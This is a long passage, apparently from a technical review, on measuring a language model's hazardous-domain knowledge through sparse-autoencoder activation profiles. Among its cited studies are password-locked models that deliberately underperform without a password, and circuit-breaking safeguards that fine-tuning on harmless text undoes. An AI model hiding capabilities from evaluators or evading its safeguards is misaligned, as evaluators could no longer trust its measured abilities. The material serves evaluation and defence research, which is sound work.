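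$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

which is low when most of the activity falls in one language. A feature active on 45% of Korean tokens and 2.5% of tokens in each of two other languages has an entropy of 0.39. If it were equally active in all three, the entropy would be 1.10.

The method also requires a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in its language. It must be active less than half as often in any other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these conditions for one of 15 languages, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early and middle layers, which might suggest that a profile from an early layer depends less on language. But Sin and colleagues found their largest gap in layer 6 of 26, so an evaluator should check this for each model and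 dictionary.

Language-specific features add to a profile's total but belong to no subject, so they lower every subject's share, as formatting features do. The 540 features average 36 per language, or a little over two in each of the model's 16 layers. The dictionary keeps 32 features per token, so two language-specific features could fill 6% of the places and occasionally displace a subject feature. The true effect of language is probably larger, because the thresholds exclude rarer features, such as one for a particular grammatical ending. English has language-specific features too, so a comparison with English depends on the difference between the two languages.

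### One biology profile in two languages

Suppose an evaluator runs the same biology questions in English and in a low-resource language and gets the following invented mean activations.

| Features | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6 | 3 |
| Other subjects | 2 | 1 |
| General grammar and punctuation | 10 | 10 |
| Language-specific | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |
| Concentration of biology | 30% | 15% |

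Biology's share is half as large in the low-resource language as in English, because the biology features are weaker and the language-specific features are stronger. If the language-specific features had risen to 6 units while all other features kept their English values, biology would have 6 of 24 units, or 25%, which is 5 percentage points below its share in English.

Leaving language-specific features out of both totals narrows the gap, with biology at 6/18 (33%) in English and 3/14 (21%) in the other language. Dividing by the subject features alone gives biology 75% in both languages, which hides the fall by half in biology activation.

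### The same task with different features

The figure of 3 units for biology is reliable only if the evaluator's list of biology features is equally complete in both languages. A list built from English examples may leave out features that the model uses for biology in another language.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found large differences of this kind for toxic language in Gemma 2 9B. They trained a simple classifier on the features for each language and compared the 20 most important features for English with those for four other languages. They also trained a classifier on English and tested it on the other languages. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most toxic texts and wrongly flags few others. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by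 the total number of distinct features across the two lists.

| Language | F1, trained on same language | F1, trained on English | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

These overlaps mean that two lists of 20 share roughly two to eight features. Lists drawn at random would share almost none, because the dictionaries have at least 16,000 features. The model therefore uses some of the same features across languages, but an evaluator who tracked only the top English features would miss most of the top features for every other language.

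Some of the mismatch may come from the texts. People insult each other differently in different languages, and annotators may apply different standards. When Gallifant and colleagues used English translations, the scores were 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese, almost identical to those for English training in the table. If language alone had caused the difference, translation should have removed much of it, unless the translations also lost the tone that made a text toxic. The overlap between the features chosen from two separate samples of English texts would be a useful baseline, because a classifier can choose differently among features that carry similar information even when the language stays the same.

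### Does weak activation mean missing knowledge?

A model that answers a question correctly in English has the relevant knowledge, even if its biology features barely activate when the same question is in Malayalam. Its failure in Malayalam is harder to explain. The prompt may not activate computations that the model could perform in that language, or the model may extract too little meaning from the text to use its knowledge.

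In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation by adding the activation that seemed to be missing. They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in a target language such as Korean. They listed the features that were the strongest on at least one token of the English solutions but on no token of the failed Korean ones. They then discarded the most common half, because those features mostly reflected general writing habits, and also the rarest tenth.

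For each remaining feature $f$, they calculated the difference $w_f$ between its mean activation in correct English solutions and in correct Korean solutions. As the model wrote its answer in Korean, they added the following to the activations in layer 20 at every token:

$$\Delta h = \alpha \sum_f w_f\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The addition is the same for every problem, so it cannot contain the answer to any particular one. If it reliably makes the model solve more problems, the model must already have had much of the ability needed.

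In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on 311 competition mathematics problems rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, closing 42% of the gap with English (56.9%). Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese and from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai. The model almost always continued to write in the target language rather than switching to English.

These gains are small. In Korean, the net gain is ten problems. If the addition corrected 30 wrong answers and spoiled 20 right ones, McNemar's test gives 10/√50, or about 1.4, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also seem to have tested the features on the same problems they used to choose them, which favours their method.

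The control experiments support the Korean result better than the Vietnamese and Thai ones. Adding randomly chosen features lowered accuracy in Korean to 46.8% but raised it in Vietnamese to 52.3%, slightly above the result for the selected features. In English, suppressing the features selected for Korean lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 50.2%, while suppressing random features lowered it only to 55.1%. Suppressing the features selected for Thai lowered accuracy only about one percentage point more than suppressing random ones.

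Song and colleagues also checked what the features respond to. Of 28 features selected for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, and they were typically weaker in Korean. One peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean. This fits their view that the Korean prompt activates the model's existing abilities too weakly. However, they chose the 40 problems for this check because the model had solved them in English, so some of the Korean solutions may have been wrong. A feature could therefore be weaker in Korean because the reasoning failed rather than because of the language itself.

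### When the model cannot use what it knows

The Swahili results better support the second explanation, that the model understands too little. Another model in the study, Qwen2.5 7B, solved 95.2% of a set of school mathematics problems in English and 15.2% in Swahili. Adding the English features raised the Swahili score to only 19.6%, closing about 6% of the gap. The model can clearly do the mathematics, so it probably fails to understand the Swahili text, and extra activation for reasoning does not provide the vocabulary.

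A low score can also come from the answer format. Gemma 2 9B solved 75.6% of the school mathematics problems in Swahili but got 8.3% on psychology questions with ten answer options, where guessing would give 10%. A score below chance suggests that the model often failed to produce an answer the grading program could read. An evaluator should read some of the answers before treating such a score as evidence of missing knowledge.

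Sin and colleagues found that raising activations does not necessarily improve answers. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to bring its activations in other languages closer to those in English, and reported an 88% improvement in Malayalam activations in layer 20. Malayalam accuracy rose from 26.3% to 27.8% on a set of science questions, but fell from 29.1% to 25.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge, about what guessing among four options would give. Before the fine-tuning, they found correlations of about −0.95 between a language's activation gap with English and its accuracy. A shortage of training text could cause both the weak activations and the poor answers, in which case raising the activations would not fix the underlying problem.

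Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, located the failure more precisely by copying activations between languages. They took reading questions that Gemma 3 4B tended to answer correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. They replaced the activations on the last token of the failing prompt with those from the successful one, one layer at a time. Accuracy was 22% when they copied layer 16 and 71% when they copied layer 17. Copying activations from a different question in the successful language gave about 26% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

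The later layers can therefore use the right content even when the rest of the prompt is in the weaker language. But the copied activations probably already contained the answer, because at layer 17 the model repeated its choice from the successful language 80% of the time. The experiment shows that the failure arises before the model has settled on an answer, but not whether the model could have worked out the answer from the text in the weaker language.

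In the same model, a dictionary missed a signal that strongly affected the output language. At the layer where the effect began, copying activations from prompts that asked for English, or adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, switched 76–97% of outputs to English. When Qian and Scherrer tried to make the same change with the dictionary's language features, the share of English outputs stayed at 0–5%, even though the dictionary reconstructed the activations well. Inactive biology features in Malayalam therefore do not rule out biology activity in the model.

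An evaluator can separate some of these possibilities by asking the model to translate the question into English before answering it. If the model translates accurately and then answers correctly, it understood the Malayalam, but the original prompt failed to elicit knowledge it could use. If it mistranslates the question but answers a professional English translation correctly, the problem is its Malayalam. If it fails in English too, the domain may be absent from the profile because the model lacks the knowledge, although a refusal or an unsuitable question format could produce the same result.

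## Tests against knowledge the model is known to have

A subject can be silent in a profile for four reasons, and an evaluator can check for each of them.

| Why the subject is silent | What a check would find |
|---|---|
| No prompt called for the knowledge | A different prompt activates the features or brings out the answer |
| The dictionary has no feature for it | Another dictionary, or a classifier trained on the activations themselves, finds a signal on the same prompts |
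| The feature has a wrong label or falls below a threshold | The feature responds to the prompts, but the profile leaves it out |
| The model lacks the knowledge | The model answers correctly only when the prompt contains the answer |

The checks are most informative when researchers already know whether the model has the knowledge, because they can then tell whether a negative result is correct.

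### The missing London boroughs

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many areas. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features. London has 32 boroughs, so they found no feature for about 13 of them.

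To find a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept's name and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature described as representing mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman would not count as a Feynman feature, but the description "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. True coverage may be higher than 60%, because a borough's feature could have ranked below the top five or had a poor description.

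Templeton and colleagues then ran similar searches for 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements common in the training text almost always had a feature, while rare ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million working features, since the rest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Its threshold was therefore roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. A laboratory technique mentioned once per 100 million tokens would be about eight times too rare, and would probably have no feature of its own even if the model could describe it.

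The dictionary's training text closely resembled the model's own, so the researchers could not tell whether frequency in the dictionary's text or in the model's text matters. If it is the dictionary's text, evaluators can fill the gaps by training the dictionary on better-chosen text.

A subject without its own feature can still activate other features, because a model can represent a concept by combining broader ones. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which can be represented by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". A London borough without its own feature probably activates features for London or for British places, which a profile would still count as geography. Missing features therefore matter most for narrow domains. They may have little effect on a measurement of all of biology, but an evaluator measuring a single family of pathogens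 may find nothing because the activity falls on general biology features.

### Features that are present but overlooked

A profile can also miss a feature that the dictionary contains. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn to see how much the answer, Sacramento, depended on it. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five most important, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most important.

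A researcher who kept the 50 most active features for each prompt would have discarded both the California and Lakers features. Without the cutoff, both would count but add little to the total compared with features that respond to the sentence's wording. An autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features per token can also drop a relevant one before the researcher sees it. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, so it shows the problem can occur but not how often.

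### Dictionaries trained on one kind of text

In a 2024 experiment, researchers tested whether a dictionary could find something they knew a model represented. They used the "refusal direction" of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model. This direction is the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. Removing it makes the model refuse less often, so the model evidently uses it.

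Two dictionaries were trained for this model with identical settings, one on general web text and the other on chat conversations. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. One of the three web-text features that contributed most to the direction responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text dictionary therefore had no single feature that matched refusal as well as the chat feature did, and a profile could easily have counted one of its main contributing features as chemistry or punctuation.

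The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on chat text with the base model captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model. But the researchers trained only one dictionary for each combination, so chance may have affected the comparison.

Medical text gives a similar result. The dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, explained 15–20% more of the variance in Gemma 2's activations than general-purpose dictionaries did. They included features as specific as one for infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain may come from format, because all the training examples had the same structure and the dictionaries had few other kinds of text to learn.

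Training a new dictionary for every subject is expensive, and the result may work badly on other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, instead left the general dictionary unchanged and trained a small second one on its errors. If $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat{x}$ is the general dictionary's reconstruction, the second dictionary learns to predict

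$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

on text from one subject. The researchers then add its prediction to $\hat{x}$. The second dictionary has 1,024 features, of which about five are active per token. The table gives the percentage of variance explained before and after the addition.

| Text | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.9 | 71.7–71.9 | 67.2 | 67.1–67.6 |
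| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |

For Qwen, the general dictionary missed 43% of the variance on chemistry text and 28% on general text. Adding new features brought chemistry to almost the same level as general text, so the model's activations on chemistry text contained regular patterns that the general dictionary had missed. These figures do not show how many of the new features represent chemical concepts rather than the format of chemistry texts.

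When Koriagin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole Qwen dictionary on UN debates, it explained 85.0% of the variance on debates but only 51.5% on general text. A profile from that dictionary would be unreliable for any subject other than the debates.

Adding features for one subject also changes the profile. If chemistry features contribute 4 of 20 units of activation and the second dictionary adds 2 more, chemistry's share rises from 20% to 27% (6 of 22), although the model has not changed. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore extend both dictionaries in the same way, and should not compare the enlarged subject with subjects that received no extra features.

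### Two dictionaries from the same data

Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains, because training starts from random values. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, dictionaries with about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when only their starting values differed. Dictionaries that keep the $k$ largest scores varied more with the starting values than those that penalise the total size of the scores.

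One dictionary could therefore have a feature for a particular toxin that another lacks. The total for a whole subject may vary less between dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that individual features often fail to recur but the spaces they jointly cover largely do. Two dictionaries could then divide biology among different features and still give it a similar total. An evaluator can test this by computing the same profile with several dictionaries.

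Delisle and Tan found that, in most of the models they tested, the features that mattered most to the model's predictions were less likely than randomly chosen features to recur in a second dictionary. They measured each feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's predictions worsened. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

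They trace this to a few extremely large activations that depend little on the text. Because of these activations, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of their ten models lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly elsewhere and cancel one another's errors. If the autoencoder limits only the number of active features, both solutions can be equally good, and each training run finds a different one.

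Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so much of the variation between dictionaries has another cause. Two Gemma 2 models never had the problem with important features. The researchers trained their dictionaries on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and dictionaries trained on more text may differ less.

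The dominant direction can also hide gaps in a dictionary. If it accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w_1}$$

A dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained. An evaluator who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that the dictionary missed almost nothing.

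### Abilities that need the right prompt

Even a complete dictionary cannot reveal knowledge that the model doesn't use on the chosen prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by fine-tuning models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

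They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. For translation from French, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability the test is supposed to detect.

Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. One example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Recovery was worse when many of the examples were wrong.

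Greenblatt and colleagues measured accuracy, not activations, but their models would still make good positive controls for a profile. An evaluator could use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then compute the profile without it. If the relevant features were inactive, the evaluator would know that the model still had the ability.

Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, tested a model whose developers had not deliberately hidden anything. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of a biological threat that experts had analysed in a report but not yet made public. Ten of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 28 points out of 100. The two who used only web search averaged 43, and an old magazine article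 on a related subject scored 36.

Esvelt, one of the report's authors, then questioned Claude himself while trying not to reveal the answers, and Claude's summary of the conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 after similar questioning, which suggests that his questions did not simply reveal the answers. However, he acknowledges that they may have contained hints and that he may have helped one model more than the other. The study also covers only one threat and one expert questioner.

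Esvelt graded answers and did not examine activations. A domain profile might have missed the difference between the two kinds of conversation, because both were about biology and the model's biology features were probably active whether its reasoning was right or wrong.

### Facts that a model recognises but never writes

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did use activations. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

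They then scored every candidate answer in two ways. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely the model is to write the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a simple classifier applied to the model's activations after it has read the question and the candidate answer. The researchers trained this classifier on separate questions, so it could not learn the test answers. For each kind of score, they defined the model's knowledge of a question as

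$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model was most likely to write "BMW", probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct answer first in only three pairs, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

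The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative difference was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator relying on the model's written answers would have counted these facts as unknown.

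Luck may explain part of the 9%. A random order of the six candidates in the Volvo example would put both correct answers on top once in 15 tries. But luck should raise the external scores too, so it is a poor explanation for the average difference. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, and another wording might have led the model to state some of the facts it never wrote.

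The result also concerns recognition more than recall, because the model had already read the correct answer when the classifier scored it. The result therefore does not show that the model could answer if the prompt did not supply the answer.

The experiment suggests that an evaluator could improve a probe corpus by adding correct and incorrect answers to the questions and comparing the activations on each, since questions alone may not activate anything that reflects a hidden fact. A domain profile would probably miss the difference, because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" belong to the same subject. Gekhman and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on the activations could detect it, but they did not test whether sparse autoencoder features could.

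### Models trained without the knowledge

Positive controls show how often a test detects knowledge that is present. To measure how often the test gives a signal when the knowledge is absent, an evaluator needs negative controls, which are models known to lack it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models that could serve this purpose, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training.

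The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge of hazardous subjects. The ordinary multiple-choice version was unreliable because always choosing the longest of the four options gave the correct answer 46% of the time. They therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without the other options in the prompt. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline.

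Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve their answers about hazardous biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards did.

Some of those other models were trained with circuit breaking, which changes a model's activations on hazardous text so that they point in directions unrelated to the original ones. These models also did badly on the questions, but fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection. Since that text was not about hazardous biology, the models must have kept much of the knowledge in their weights.

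Circuit breaking would be a hard test for a domain profile. A dictionary made for the original model would probably show little hazardous biology afterward, because circuit breaking deliberately disrupts the activations that the dictionary's features describe. An evaluator could then mistake suppressed knowledge for missing knowledge. The distinction matters most for models that anyone can download, since users could restore the knowledge with a little harmless-looking fine-tuning.

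### What a profile should show on these models

The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They can therefore process at least some text about hazardous biology, and the related features may be active even though the models have not learned the facts. This makes them useful for testing what a profile measures. An evaluator could run the same questions, without any passage, through three kinds of model and compare the results with these predictions.

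| Model | If the profile follows vocabulary | If it follows knowledge | If it follows the answer the model is about to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Active | Active | Active |
| Password-locked, without the password | Active | Active | Silent |
| Filtered | Active | Silent | Silent |

O'Brien and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues, and Esvelt scored answers, while Gekhman and colleagues applied a classifier to activations, so none of the results above is a domain profile. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could study how removing training data changes a model's internal mechanisms.

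Profiling both the filtered and unfiltered models would provide the two error rates needed to interpret inactive features. Suppose that features for hazardous biology are active on 90 of 100 questions in the unfiltered model and on 80 in the filtered one. If we initially put the probability that a model knows the answer to a question at 50%, finding the features inactive would lower it only to 33%. If the features were instead active on just 10 questions in the filtered model, the same finding would lower it to 10%.

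The unfiltered model is a weak positive control if an evaluator uses every question. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50% on the public multiple-choice test, barely above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. An evaluator should therefore use only the questions that the unfiltered model answers correctly without seeing the options.

Another difficulty is that the models come from separate training runs, so each needs its own dictionary or one trained on both models. The training text for these dictionaries should include hazardous biology, or they may lack the relevant features for both models. Training several dictionaries for each model would help separate the effect of filtering from chance.

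Filtering also removes vocabulary. If the filtered model has rarely seen the technical terms in a question, its features may be inactive because it has not learned the words. O'Brien and colleagues trained another model that may help. In the last stage of its training, they kept documents containing the listed terms if a classifier judged them acceptable. That model should have learned more of the vocabulary, so inactive features on the same questions would be better evidence that a profile depends on knowledge. All of these models are small, and error rates measured on them may not apply to much larger ones.

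## Studies of hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber domains

Researchers who test models on hazardous subjects rarely know beforehand what a model has learned, and they cannot publish the most dangerous material as test questions, so they use substitutes such as questions from a neighbouring subject or published research papers. The meaning of a low reading therefore depends on which texts they used to choose a domain's features and which texts they used to measure those features.

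### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Several of these studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built for this purpose. Their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes 1,520 four-choice questions on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemical security. Later studies used a version with 1,273 biology and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, so scores on the two versions may differ slightly.

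The questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it. Experts removed any questions they judged too sensitive, including 122 on biosecurity. Li and colleagues then used those 122 to test whether the public questions could substitute for more sensitive ones. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after training to remove hazardous knowledge. This supports the substitution, at least when the sensitive questions are also multiple-choice.

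According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

The multiple-choice format only requires a model to pick one of four answers. It doesn't test whether the model can recall a fact unprompted, plan a project, notice a mistake or help someone through a long conversation. A model without the relevant knowledge can also score above chance by picking the longest option, which O'Brien and colleagues found is often correct.

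The multiple-choice format also affects activation profiles, because the three wrong options are part of the prompt and activate features too. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,090 (49%) ask about assembly code, program functions or network packets. These questions may activate features for code far more than features labeled "cybersecurity", so an evaluator who counted only the cybersecurity features could get a low reading from a model that answers well.

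Of the three domains, chemistry has the least evidence. It has the fewest questions, and none of the studies below measured features for hazardous chemistry. The closest result is from Koriagin and colleagues, who found that general dictionaries work less well on ordinary chemistry text than on general text.

### Features chosen on a hazard corpus

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this by changing the values of biology features. They first had to establish which answers the model knew. The chat version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered 44.0% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. When they asked each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders, the model answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly every time.

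If the model had answered 13.5% of the questions reliably and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 35%. The other 9 points may come from partial knowledge or from shortcuts. The stricter test removes the effect of preferring a particular letter, but a model that picks the longest option will pick the same one in every order, so some of the 172 correct answers may still be lucky. These figures are also out of date, since the next small Gemma model, Gemma 2 2B, passed the stricter test on 522 questions (41%).

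Farrell and colleagues examined one feature, number 9163, in a dictionary trained on web text. They ran 176,000 tokens each of web text and WMDP biology questions through the model. The feature's activation reached 10.88 on the biology questions, where its strongest examples concerned natural selection, mutation and fitness. On the web text, it reached 2.6, on passages about adaptation, survival and advantages.

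The two sets of examples have similar subjects, unlike those that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT's neurons, but their activation strength differs by a factor of four. A researcher with only the web sample might have dismissed feature 9163 as a weak feature for competitive advantage. A larger web sample would probably have contained stronger examples. The feature also responds to ordinary evolutionary biology, so even a high activation would be weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

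Setting this feature to zero had no noticeable effect. On a question the model had answered correctly, it still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. A feature can therefore be inactive while the model uses the knowledge the feature seems to represent. The model switched to a wrong answer only when the researchers forced the feature's value down to between about −18 and −20. Such values never occur naturally, so the wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge was stored in the feature. In this model, pushing the activations in random directions at the same tokens reduced accuracy just as much, although it had a much smaller effect in Gemma 2 2B.

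To choose larger groups of features, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each feature was active on the collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that were active too often on WikiText and, of the rest, kept those most often active on the papers.

Those corpora differ in subject and style as well as hazard, since the papers are technical writing about biology and WikiText is encyclopaedic prose on many subjects. The chosen features could respond to dangerous pathogens, to biology in general or to the way scientists write. If they are inactive on a new text, the text probably doesn't resemble the papers, but this doesn't show whether the model has learned hazardous information.

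A corpus of harmless biology papers would be a better comparison. Li and colleagues collected such texts but used WikiText instead because their unlearning method worked better with it. That method also badly damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology, as we would expect if the comparison did not separate hazardous biology from other biology.

### Features chosen by their labels

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) turned the same idea into a guardrail, a check that runs each time someone uses the model. They chose features in two ways, so their study is useful for comparing those methods.

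The main version again compares activations on two corpora. For biology, these were the WMDP papers and WikiText. For cybersecurity, the researchers replaced the papers with material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They scored features by their squared activations, kept those with the highest ratios between the two corpora, and selected a small group that was strongest on the hazard corpus. For each new prompt $x$, the guardrail then calculates

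$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

The share of a prompt's tokens that activate a chosen feature, $\rho$, is a simple activation profile for a single subject. If 12 of a prompt's 40 tokens activate a chosen feature, $\rho$ is 30%. The guardrail forces the chosen features to large negative values only if $\rho$ is higher than on 95% of WikiText passages.

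On the 522 questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, the guardrail reduced accuracy from 100% to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Farrell and colleagues' method reduced it only to 59.2%. Features chosen on research papers therefore transferred well to exam questions.

However, the tests of harmless questions left out the subjects most likely to cause false alarms. Muhamed and colleagues tested the biology guardrail with questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and accuracy on these stayed above 99%. For the cybersecurity guardrail, they replaced computer science with biology. A biology guardrail that reacted to all biology, or a cybersecurity guardrail that reacted to all computing, could therefore have passed these tests.

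The second version needs no hazard corpus to choose the features. The researchers searched the descriptions in the Neuronpedia directory for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant features for each. Without WikiText to set the threshold for $\rho$, they tried several values and got the best results with 60% for biology and 20% for cybersecurity. This version also outperformed Farrell and colleagues' method, although choosing the thresholds that gave the best results probably helped. The gap between the thresholds suggests that a $\rho$ of 30% can mean something quite different in biology than in cybersecurity.

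Each method can miss features that the other finds. An evaluator who chooses features by activation can find relevant ones whose descriptions are wrong or missing, but may also pick up features for technical prose. Choosing by label lets the evaluator read and reject each description, but the result depends on the texts the descriptions were based on. A search for "Biology" also returns general biology features that have no specific link to hazards. The study does not show which method is better, because the two versions also used different dictionaries and thresholds. An evaluator could use both methods and report how many features the two lists share.

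When $\rho$ is low, the guardrail does nothing and leaves the model's knowledge intact. A low value supports leaving a prompt alone if the prompt resembles the texts on which the researchers tested the guardrail, but it isn't evidence that the model would be unable to answer.

### Safe-SAIL and the problem of rare subjects

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for features much more widely. They trained dictionaries for five layers of Qwen2.5 3B, a small chat model from Alibaba, and published descriptions of 1,758 safety-related features. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terror, but not biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The method could apply to those subjects too.

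To find the features, the researchers used pairs of texts instead of two unrelated corpora. One text in each pair contained a sensitive concept. A language model rewrote it without the concept while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, Weng and colleagues calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Q_C}{Q_C + Q_D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{Q_C}{n}$$

where $Q_C$ is the number of texts with the concept that activate the feature, $Q_D$ is the number of rewritten texts that activate it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. They kept features with a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2, using more than 70 categories of risk.

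Suppose a feature is active on 30 of 100 texts with the concept and on 5 of the rewritten ones. It passes, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.30. A general feature that is active on 90 of the texts with the concept and 45 of the rewritten ones has a precision of 0.67 and fails. In biology, this test could remove features for technical prose and ordinary genetics, which a comparison with WikiText would keep. But it would also remove a very specific feature that is active on only 10% of the texts with the concept, even if it is never active on the rewritten ones.

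The number of features they found depended heavily on $k$, the number of features the dictionary keeps for each token. The table shows the results for one type of activation in layer 17, with 20,480 features in each dictionary.

| Features kept ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Safety-related features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
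| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary that reconstructed the activations most accurately had no features that passed the test. A profile computed from it would contain none of the four subjects, even though the model was the same. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide for choosing a dictionary to study a rare subject.

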